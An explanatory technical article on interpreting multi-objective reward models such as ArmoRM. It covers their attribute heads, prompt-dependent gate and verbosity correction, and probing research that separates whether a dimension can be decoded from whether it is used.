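# When a reward dimension is used and when it is merely present: interpreting multi-objective reward models

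## Reward models that score several attributes

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that estimates how good people would find the response. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judges, who cannot read every response a model writes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also mentions two other uses: data filtering and best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to one prompt and the software keeps the highest-scoring one.

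A language model trained on a faulty reward model tends to pick up the fault. In a familiar case, the reward model favours long responses regardless of quality, and the language model learns to write more than the question needs. An ordinary reward model returns a single number, so a developer can't see from the score that length raised it. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proposed building the score from named parts. In their illustration, 40% of a response's high score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who can see that split can recognise the bias and, if the parts are adjustable, remove it. The proposal works only if the named parts do what their names suggest, and a part can predict its attribute accurately and appear in the output while barely affecting the score.

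### Comparisons and ratings

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator, or another language model, sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses into the probability that A wins:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

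Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice, averaged over all pairs:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

This loss is 0.69 for a tie, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero, and only the gaps between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. A score of 0.7 on one prompt can't be compared with 0.7 on another.

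Some datasets rate each response on several attributes. UltraFeedback, for example, has separate ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, along with an overall score. Before training, developers often reduce such ratings to pairs that record only which response is better. Wang and colleagues object that this discards information, because a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 becomes indistinguishable from a pair rated 2 and 3. A regression model instead predicts each rating directly, and training minimises the squared difference between prediction and rating. Each named attribute predicted this way is a dimension. Each prediction can be interpreted on its own because it lies on a rating scale, but the predictions do not yet rank responses. If one response is more helpful and the other is safer, ranking them requires a rule that combines the two ratings into one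 score.

### How ArmoRM arrives at a score

Wang and colleagues used this idea to build ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which they released openly. Its backbone is Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 network without the output layer that would normally predict the next word. The backbone processes the prompt x and the response y together and produces a long feature vector, f(x, y), at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The rest of the model receives no other information about the response. Wang and colleagues took the backbone's parameters from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, which came from the same open-source project as the training recipe described by Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024). They kept these parameters frozen (fixed), so the features already reflected pairwise preferences before any named attribute was introduced.

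On top of the backbone sit 19 heads. A head is the output that predicts one dimension's rating, and in ArmoRM every head is linear: it multiplies each entry of the feature vector by a learned weight and adds up the products. The ratings come from these datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
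| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | rating by a judge model |

An eighth dataset, with 2,400 mathematics examples, adds ratings to UltraFeedback's instruction-following dimension. The datasets used different scales (0–4 in HelpSteer, 1–10 in UltraFeedback, true or false in BeaverTails), so Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. They kept dimensions with similar names separate. Helpfulness, for example, has two heads because 200 annotators in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback under a different rubric.

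Merging the datasets leaves most of the table of ratings empty, since no example has more than five of the 19. Wang and colleagues computed the loss only on the ratings that exist. Write wᵢ for the weights of head i and rᵢ for the rating it has to predict. With the backbone frozen, the total loss is, up to constant factors,

Σᵢ Σ (wᵢ · f(x, y) − rᵢ)²

where the inner sum runs over the examples that have a rating on dimension i. Each wᵢ occurs in its own inner sum and nowhere else. Fitting the 19 heads together is therefore the same as fitting 19 separate regressions, and Wang and colleagues could do it with a standard linear-regression routine on a CPU. The safety head depends on the 30,000 BeaverTails examples alone. Delete the other 18 heads and it stays exactly as it is.

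The part that combines the heads is the gate, a small network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its input is the backbone's vector at the end of the prompt. Because the backbone processes text from left to right, that vector contains nothing about the response, and any two responses to one prompt get the same treatment. The gate's last operation, a softmax, converts its 19 outputs into positive shares that sum to one, the gate weights. Wang and colleagues wanted weights that change with the prompt because safety should count heavily where a prompt invites a dangerous answer and matters much less in a request for help with mathematics. The score is then a weighted sum:

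R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) × r′ᵢ(x, y)

Here gᵢ(x) is the gate weight of dimension i, and r′ᵢ is the output of head i after the verbosity correction. The correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity head from every other head to remove their correlation with verbosity. Before the correction, most heads correlated strongly with verbosity, so a sum with non-negative weights would also have favored longer responses.

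Wang and colleagues went back to comparisons to train the gate. They froze the heads as well as the backbone and minimised the Bradley-Terry loss on close to a million response pairs from ten preference datasets. They also multiplied the scores inside the loss by a single number β, initially 100. The scale of the ratings explains why a multiplier is useful. Without it, a gap of 0.05 between two scores would mean a winning probability of just 0.51, whereas with β at 100 it means 0.99.

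The heads were fully trained before the gate was added, using a loss that measures accuracy on ratings and contains no gate weight. The gate's loss measures how well the final score ranks pairs and has no term that rewards using every head, so training does not guarantee that a given head will affect the final score. If the pairs rank just as well without the honesty head, perhaps because another head already carries the same information, the gate can give honesty a weight near zero without increasing its loss. The honesty head still predicts honesty ratings as accurately as before.

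The gate as a whole does improve accuracy. In the EMNLP 2024 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues replaced it with 19 weights learned in the same setup but fixed across prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known better answers, fell from 89.0 to 84.9. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied the backbone had scored 83.6 on its own, so the named dimensions with fixed weights gained little over a single score, and most of the improvement came with weights that depend on the prompt. Nearly all of the difference between fixed weights and the gate came from two categories, Reasoning (92.5 with fixed weights, 97.3 with the gate) and Chat Hard, a set of conversations with deceptively good wrong answers (62.3 and 76.8). On ordinary chat, the fixed weights did slightly better.

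That experiment concerns the gate and doesn't show which heads it relies on, and the heads' names can mislead. In a blog post about the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues list the three coefficients of largest magnitude for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest, at 0.199, is for code complexity, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains code. UltraFeedback's instruction following, which sounds far more relevant, is third at 0.079. One prompt is little evidence of how the model behaves in general, but it is enough to show that a dimension's importance can't be inferred from its label alone.

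### Multi-attribute reward models in 2026

ArmoRM's score of 89.0 put it first on the RewardBench leaderboard when it was released in May 2024, nearly five points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. (Some tables, including the one in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), give 90.8 because they leave out a fifth category, which the official score counts at half weight.) By September 2025 ArmoRM had dropped to 24th, according to the ranking in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a larger model that also predicts several attributes and combines them with a gate, was third in the same ranking.

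In most categories of the harder benchmark by Malik and colleagues, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. In 2025, ArmoRM scored 66.5 and QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7, half a point below the best system in the table, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, another model with attribute heads and a gate, scored 73.9, but the single-score model it was built from already scored 73.1, so good results for this family depend heavily on the backbone.

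Since then, single-score models have moved ahead. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which returns just one number, at 84.1 on the same benchmark. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and are robust to differences in style, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 69.2 for ArmoRM and 96.0 for a Skywork variant trained with 40 million preference pairs. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the gap; the amount and quality of preference data probably explain much of it. These benchmarks grade only the final ranking, so a model could reach the same accuracy with its safety head in full use or switched off.

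Researchers still study ArmoRM because its parts are open to inspection. It is the only multi-objective model among the five that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines for social bias. Newer work keeps the architecture but drops the named ratings. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) uses linear heads and a gate, with extra training terms that push the heads to specialise. In *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues, a separate group centred on Saarland University, train 20 heads and a prompt-only gate directly on preference pairs, then have a language model describe each head from examples. They point out that a gate weight shows which prompts a head receives, not how the head judges the responses. The same difficulty arises with ArmoRM's named heads.

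### The example model

A reward model with nineteen heads and a continuously varying gate is too complex to follow by hand. A toy model with five dimensions and invented numbers has the same structure and allows exact calculation. Its gate distinguishes only two kinds of prompt. Ordinary prompts make up 95% of the total, and hazardous prompts, which could easily draw out an unsafe response, make up the other 5%.

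| Dimension | Gate weight, ordinary prompts | Gate weight, hazardous prompts | Standard deviation within a prompt | Verbosity correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | minus 0.5 × verbosity |
| Correctness | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | minus 0.5 × verbosity |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | none |
| Safety | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.02 (ordinary), 0.40 (hazardous) | none |
| Verbosity | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | none |

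The standard deviation measures how much a head's output varies between responses to the same prompt, on the rating scale from 0 to 1. It is small for coherence because the language model that generates the responses almost always writes coherently. Safety scores vary just as little on ordinary prompts, where hardly any response could do harm, but they vary a lot on hazardous prompts, where some responses are refusals and others comply. The zero for verbosity means a weight too small to matter, since a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

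Within a prompt, helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.9 with each other, and each correlates at 0.625 with verbosity. All other correlations are zero. The verbosity correction subtracts half the verbosity output from helpfulness and from correctness, which is the amount that brings their correlation with verbosity down to zero. On an ordinary prompt the score is therefore

0.40 × (helpfulness − 0.5 × verbosity) + 0.05 × (correctness − 0.5 × verbosity) + 0.50 × coherence + 0.05 × safety

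Suppose the heads rate two answers to a cooking question. The longer answer gets 0.80 for helpfulness, 0.75 for correctness, 0.90 for coherence, 0.95 for safety and 0.60 for verbosity. The correction for verbosity lowers helpfulness to 0.50 and correctness to 0.45, so the score is 0.200 + 0.0225 + 0.450 + 0.0475 = 0.720. The shorter answer has the same coherence and safety ratings, with 0.60 for helpfulness, 0.55 for correctness and 0.40 for verbosity, and scores 0.675. The longer answer wins by 0.045. Coherence makes up well over half of each score, but it doesn't contribute to the difference because both answers have the same coherence rating.

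Even when all five heads of a reward model predict their ratings well, it can be unclear which dimensions the model uses. In a hypothetical model, coherence has the largest gate weight on 95% of prompts, but its score barely changes from one response to the next. Correctness varies ten times as much, but on those prompts it has a tenth of coherence's weight, and it is highly correlated with helpfulness. Safety has a weight of 0.05 on ordinary prompts and 0.80 on the rare hazardous ones. Verbosity has no gate weight on any prompt, but the correction subtracts it from two other heads.

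## When a dimension counts as present

A dimension is present when the model has a head for it and that head predicts held-out ratings, meaning ratings kept back from training, better than chance. Saying that a reward model has an honesty dimension is less specific, because it can mean any of three things: the model has an output labelled honesty, that output predicts honesty ratings for new responses, or the backbone's feature vector holds information about honesty, whether or not any head uses it. The first and third can each be true without the second. A head with random weights exists but predicts nothing, and a researcher may be able to recover honesty ratings from the feature vector of a model that has only a single score and no honesty head.

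The chance baseline depends on the data. For a head that outputs a number, the natural baseline is to predict the average rating for every response. For true-or-false labels, it is to always predict the more common label. Even a head that beats these baselines may have learned little about responses. For example, suppose half the prompts in a safety test set are hazardous and half are ordinary, and that 60% of responses to the hazardous prompts are unsafe, compared with 2% of responses to the ordinary ones. Always answering "safe" is right 69% of the time. A head that uses only the prompt, answering "unsafe" if it is hazardous and "safe" otherwise, is right 79% of the time. This head is present by the definition above, but it can never help to rank two responses to the same prompt, because it gives them the same rating.

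In the preprint that introduced ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues report the whole model's accuracy on RewardBench but no held-out accuracy for individual heads. Most of the 19 heads probably predict ratings better than always guessing the average would, since each was trained on thousands of examples, but the preprint's results don't show this for each one.

### ArmoRM's heads are probes

A probe is a simple model, often linear, trained to predict a property from the internal state of a network whose parameters stay fixed. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2022) traces it to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. Researchers later probed the hidden states of translation systems and image-recognition networks. If the probe predicts well, the property is decodable, meaning that the state contains information about it in a form the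 probe can read.

ArmoRM's heads are linear regressions on a frozen backbone, so they are probes in this sense, and Wang and colleagues call the procedure "linear probing". Researchers normally measure a probe's accuracy and then discard the probe. ArmoRM keeps its probes and computes the score from their outputs, but a head's accuracy doesn't show how much that head contributes to the score.

A reward model can encode a dimension that its score ignores. Suppose a single-score model has a backbone with two features, a and b, that vary independently between responses, and it returns r = a. If honesty ratings equal b, a linear probe with weights (0, 1) predicts them perfectly, even though changing b never changes r. Similarly, an ArmoRM head with a gate weight near zero can predict its ratings well while barely affecting the final score.

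### Why decodable does not mean used

Belinkov notes that researchers have sometimes taken a probe's success as evidence of how the network does its task. That inference assumes that the probe's accuracy comes from the network's state and not from the probe's own learning, that the network encoded the property because its task required it, and that removing the property would change the output. Work published between 2019 and 2021 tested these assumptions one at a time, mostly on small language models and grammatical properties.

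*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 labels and kept it wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word, and it can then label the test sentences because the same words recur there. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have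 done nearly as well on the real task by memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered control accuracy to 80.6% and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputed the design of control tasks. It pointed out that the ideal solver is a lookup table, and that the random labels are fixed for each word, unlike in language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when a trained network was replaced with a random one, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Selectivity is still used despite these objections, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents it as the baseline for judging probes.

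Control tasks don't transfer directly to reward-model heads. Belinkov observes that they suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of sentences. Whole responses rarely recur, so memorising a random label for one doesn't help with another. But prompts recur when a dataset contains several responses to each. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solved a similar problem for probes that predict success or failure from a model's hidden states along a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position, so a control probe can learn only each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar control for a reward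 model would shuffle ratings among the responses to each prompt. The safety head that uses only the prompt would do as well on shuffled ratings as on real ones, which would show that its score doesn't depend on the response.

Even when information really is in a network's state, it may be there for reasons unconnected with the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network on about 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, where tense can't help because it never varies. They trained a second on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed both for tense. For one architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the first network and 82.9% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. The results for grammatical number, singular or plural,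 were similar. The past-tense data contained some errors, since the sorting rules agreed with existing tense labels in only 89% of cases, but this can hardly explain two nearly identical results.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on general text. In a related comparison, the same architecture's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when it started with random vectors. ArmoRM's backbone has a similar history, because Llama-3 learned from general text before it was trained on preferences. A head that predicts code readability may rely on information that Llama-3 learned from code on the internet and did not need for the preference training.

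Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task that rules out such leftovers. The inputs are strings of the letters a and b, and one string "follows" from another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted a letter c at random into half the strings. A probe could tell which strings contained a c well above chance, although c was noise for the task. Networks with smaller internal states encoded less of this noise. An 8-billion-parameter backbone has much more spare capacity than these networks, so it should commonly encode incidental information.

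### Removing a property and watching the output

These results don't show whether a given network depends on a given property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting a property from the final vectors of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the vectors so that the probe could no longer read anything from them, and repeated this with new probes until the latest one's accuracy was within a point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. If BERT relies on the property at that stage, its predictions should get worse. Because deleting anything from a vector may do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. With intact vectors, BERT predicted the right word about 94%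 of the time.

| Property | Commonest label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
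| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did not make word prediction worse. Coarse part of speech was only somewhat easier to decode, but removing it reduced word prediction performance by 32 points. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction after removal was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but one clear case, such as the start of a phrase, is enough to refute the claim that a model uses everything that can be decoded from it.

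The table also shows why the random deletions matter. Removing syntactic relations caused a very large drop, but little of it is attributable to syntax, because the removal took away 738 directions and the random control did almost as much harm.

In the tests behind the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing information about where phrases start or end lowered it to 56.9% and 56.2% respectively, slightly below the random controls of 57.5% and 57.3%. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to matter a little on those inputs. Removal also had more effect in BERT's middle layers, so a null result at the last layer doesn't rule out use at an earlier one. Anyone who claims that a network doesn't use a property therefore has to specify the inputs and the layer.

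Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and that it also deletes properties correlated with the target. The second limit would be a serious problem in the example model, where the outputs for helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.9 within a prompt. Removing everything linearly related to correctness would also remove 81% of the variance in helpfulness (0.9 squared), so a change in the score could come from removing either one. If a model has explicit heads, a researcher can avoid some of this problem by altering a head's output directly.

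However, some evidence does link successful probing to use. Belinkov cites a 2021 study in which a model's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract from it. He also describes a 2018 experiment that used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model's predictions improved on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model uses. A successful probe is therefore a good reason to test whether a model uses a property, but it can't replace that test.

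An unsuccessful probe can be more informative than a successful one, as Ravichander and colleagues remark, and for a reward model this can be made exact. With the prompt fixed, ArmoRM's gate weights are constants and its heads are linear, so the score is a linear function of the feature vector. A linear regression on honesty ratings could therefore choose the score, after rescaling, as its prediction. If the score's correlation with the ratings is ρ, it explains a share ρ² of their variance, and the best linear probe explains at least as much. So if the best linear probe for the responses to a prompt explains only 4% of the variance in their honesty ratings, the score's correlation with those ratings is at most 0.2, whatever the gate does. There is no matching lower limit, since in the two-feature model the probe explains all the variance but the correlation is zero.

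### MRMBench

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied probing systematically to reward models in *Probing Preference Representations*; the AAAI conference published a shorter version in 2026. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades responses by level of harm. The other five sets of labels come from HelpSteer, which also supplied five of ArmoRM's heads. An easy version of the benchmark merges the grades into two labels per task, and a hard version merges them into three. For each task, Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model, train a linear classifier on its final feature vector with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examples, and measure accuracy on about 1,000 other examples.

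They conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their representations but struggle to capture every dimension at once. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average, 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one (the text of the paper gives 64.5%, the table 67.0%). Four of the 16 models in the main table show what lies behind such averages on the easy version:

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
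|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 | 86.5 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 79.9 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1 | 83.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.8 | 79.5 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

The main results omit the score that constant guessing would get, which makes the table hard to interpret. Five of the 16 models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would be a strange coincidence unless about 91% of the test responses have the same label. RM-Gemma-2B scores 54.5% on harmlessness in the easy version and 45.5% in the hard one. These add up to 100%, as they would if its classifier called every response harmful in one version and harmless in the other. If the classifiers are making constant guesses, 90.9% on complexity is no evidence that anything is decodable, and this small model's apparent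 lead on correctness and coherence may not be meaningful either. For helpfulness, Huo and colleagues report a split of roughly 42% to 58% after merging. If the test set has the same split, accuracies of 66% to 72% are better than constant guessing. The evidence of presence is clearest for harmlessness, where GPM's 90.9% is far above what a constant guess could score.

The low scores do not prove that a dimension is absent. Huo and colleagues trained each classifier for a single pass over the data at a small learning rate, so some classifiers may not have finished learning. Two models in the hard version have the same coherence accuracy of 17.9%, well below chance for three labels.

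FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1 is very probably the Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. If so, its row shows what a linear probe can read from the same feature vectors that ArmoRM's heads receive. The probe can read harmlessness to a considerable degree, but the results do not demonstrate that it can read complexity. The row does not test ArmoRM's gate. QRM has its own heads and gate, but its row does not test them either, because the benchmark fits new classifiers to the feature vector.

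Huo and colleagues also report that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model works in training. They trained ten reward models, from two base models and with 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, and used each to train a language model. On every dimension, accuracy on the benchmark's hard version correlated above 0.8 with the language model's win rate. This correlation makes MRMBench a plausible way to choose between reward models, but it doesn't show that the reward models use what the probes decode. A larger base model or more preference data could improve both the feature vectors and the reward scores.

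### Inference-time probing

The same paper goes further with a method that it calls inference-time probing, which is meant to identify the dimensions on which a reward model relies for a particular response. It works as follows. For each dimension, Huo and colleagues divide 1,000 validation examples by label, for instance into harmful and harmless, and compute a centroid for each group, a vector that represents the group's typical feature vector. (They use the k-means clustering algorithm for this.) For a new prompt and response with feature vector h, they then compute the Euclidean distance to each centroid c:

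d = ‖h − c‖

A small distance to the harmlessness centroids is interpreted as a sign that the reward relies more on whether the response is harmful, and a large distance as a sign that it relies less on this. In one example, a request for pipe bomb instructions lies close to the harmlessness centroids.

The formula contains h and c but not the output weights that turn h into a reward. In a single-score model the reward is h · w, where w is the vector of those weights. If w is set to zero, every response gets the same reward, so the model uses no dimension at all. If the sign of w is reversed, the ranking of responses reverses. The distances stay the same in both cases, so the method gives the same result for what the model relies on. The distances therefore can't measure whether the model uses a dimension.

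In the two-feature model, the reward is a, and b has no effect. If b encodes harm, with the harmful centroid at (0, 1) and the harmless one at (0, −1), a response at (0, 0.9) lies 0.1 from the harmful centroid, so the method wrongly indicates strong reliance on harmlessness. Moving the response to (0, −0.9), from clearly harmful to clearly harmless, leaves its reward at zero.

The distance isn't good evidence of presence either. A dimension is decodable when the centroids for its labels are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The distance from one new response to the nearest centroid doesn't measure that separation and may largely reflect subject matter. The harmlessness centroids come from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose texts deal with harmful requests, so a question about pipe bombs would land near them even if the network couldn't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.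 The other five dimensions draw on HelpSteer, and their centroids average over much the same kind of text.

Huo and colleagues did find a practical use for the distances. While training a language model by reinforcement learning, they skipped every response that lay farther than a set threshold from all the centroids. The resulting model had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. They ran each method only once, but random skipping is a sensible control. The filter probably helps because a reward model's scores are less reliable on text unlike the labelled examples. If so, it would work whichever dimensions the reward depends on.

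## The coefficient a dimension receives

Inference-time probing fails because its distances ignore the weights that turn features into a score. In a model with named heads, the corresponding weight is each head's effective coefficient, the number that multiplies its raw output in the score. For most of ArmoRM's heads, this is the gate weight. The verbosity head is the exception because the verbosity correction subtracts its output from the other heads' outputs before the gate weights them.

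Write zᵢ for the raw output of head i, gᵢ for its gate weight on the prompt in question, and λᵢ for its correction factor, the multiple of the verbosity output that the correction subtracts from it. With v standing for verbosity, the corrected output is zᵢ − λᵢzᵥ, and the score is

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(zᵢ − λᵢzᵥ) = Σᵢ gᵢzᵢ − (Σᵢ gᵢλᵢ)zᵥ

Collecting everything that multiplies the same raw output gives the effective coefficients:

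cᵢ = gᵢ for every head other than verbosity

cᵥ = gᵥ − Σᵢ gᵢλᵢ

If one raw output rises by 0.1 and the others stay fixed, the score changes by 0.1 times that head's coefficient. On ordinary prompts, the score of the example model becomes

0.40 × helpfulness + 0.05 × correctness + 0.50 × coherence + 0.05 × safety − 0.225 × verbosity

The last coefficient is 0 − (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5). On hazardous prompts, where helpfulness has a gate weight of only 0.10, the same calculation gives −0.075. The correction factors are the same for every prompt, but verbosity's coefficient varies because it also depends on the gate weights of the corrected heads.

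Verbosity is used on both kinds of prompt, because changing its output while the other heads stay fixed changes the score. A reader looking only at the gate weights might infer that it is gated out. In the cooking example, the longer answer gains a lead of 0.08 from helpfulness and 0.01 from correctness. Its verbosity output is 0.20 higher, which reduces that 0.09 lead by half, or 0.045.

### Choosing the correction factors

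Wang and colleagues choose each λᵢ so that the corrected head has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. For Pearson correlation, λᵢ is the correlation between head i and verbosity, multiplied by the head's standard deviation and divided by verbosity's. For helpfulness in the example model, this is 0.625 × 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.5.

Verbosity can have a negative coefficient in a model that doesn't favour short answers. In the example model, more verbose answers tend to get higher raw ratings for helpfulness and correctness, and the negative term cancels the effect of those higher ratings on the score. Across many answers to one ordinary prompt, the score has zero correlation with verbosity. The coefficient of −0.225 describes the effect on the score of more verbosity with no gain in the other ratings.

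For ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares how the two heads rank the responses and ignores the size of the differences. If every corrected head instead had zero Pearson correlation with verbosity on some set of responses, any sum of the heads with fixed weights would too, because covariances add. Spearman correlations don't combine this way, so nineteen heads that each have zero Spearman correlation with verbosity can still produce a score that is somewhat correlated with it.

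The correction also depends on the reference data, which is UltraFeedback even for heads trained on other datasets, such as the five for code. Suppose that on some group of prompts the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity is only 0.3, with the same standard deviations as before. A factor of 0.24 would remove that correlation. Subtracting 0.5 times verbosity would instead give the corrected helpfulness output a correlation of −0.32 with verbosity, introducing a bias towards brevity on those prompts.

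The paper's equation adjusts "each reward objective", which, read literally, includes the verbosity head itself. Subtracting λᵥ times verbosity from itself leaves (1 − λᵥ)zᵥ, which correlates perfectly with verbosity unless λᵥ equals 1. The literal rule therefore sets λᵥ to 1 and cancels the head completely. The alternative is to exempt the head by setting λᵥ to 0. The choice makes no difference in the example model, because verbosity's gate weight is zero, but in general it changes the meaning of that gate weight.

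Suppose the example gate moved 0.30 of its weight to verbosity on an ordinary prompt and scaled the other weights to 70% of their former values. The correction to the other heads would then contribute −0.1575 to verbosity's coefficient. If the verbosity head is exempt from the correction, its own weight adds 0.30, so the coefficient becomes +0.1425 and the score favours verbosity. If the correction cancels the verbosity head, the coefficient is −0.1575, and the weight on verbosity only shrinks every score gap by 30%, which brings the predicted winning probabilities closer to 0.5. A large gate weight on verbosity could therefore indicate either a preference for detail or an uncertain prediction, depending on the correction's entry for verbosity.

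Every other head's coefficient is its gate weight, so it can't be negative. This matters for HelpSteer's complexity rating, which NVIDIA defines as the intellectual depth needed to write a response. A lower rating might well be better when a prompt asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old. ArmoRM's gate can reduce complexity's weight almost to zero, but it can't make complexity count against a response. Any penalty for complexity has to come through other heads, for instance if the helpfulness head gives a lower rating to an answer that is too difficult.

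### The model card's example

Wang and colleagues released ArmoRM through RLHFlow, an open-source project. In the model card, the page that accompanies the model's files, RLHFlow calculates the coefficients for one prompt. The prompt is the request for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a bare list of nine words, one of them repeated. Both come from HelpSteer's validation data.

The code stores the correction as a 19-by-19 matrix. Ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere would leave all the heads unchanged, so the correction comes from placing −λᵢ where the verbosity row meets the column for head i. Multiplying the gate weights by the transpose of this matrix gives the effective coefficients. The code then multiplies these by the raw head outputs, sums the products and checks that the total matches the model's score to within about 0.001. The coefficients therefore account for the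 whole score, apart from rounding.

The code prints the three coefficients with the largest absolute values:

| Dimension | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| HelpSteer verbosity | −0.109 |
| UltraFeedback instruction following | 0.079 |

The first and third coefficients are gate weights. The second, for verbosity, can't be one because it is negative and a softmax produces only positive numbers. It is negative because the amounts of verbosity subtracted from the other heads add up to more than its own gate weight contributes. Verbosity ranks second in the table because the table sorts by absolute value, and it would rank last of the 19 by signed value.

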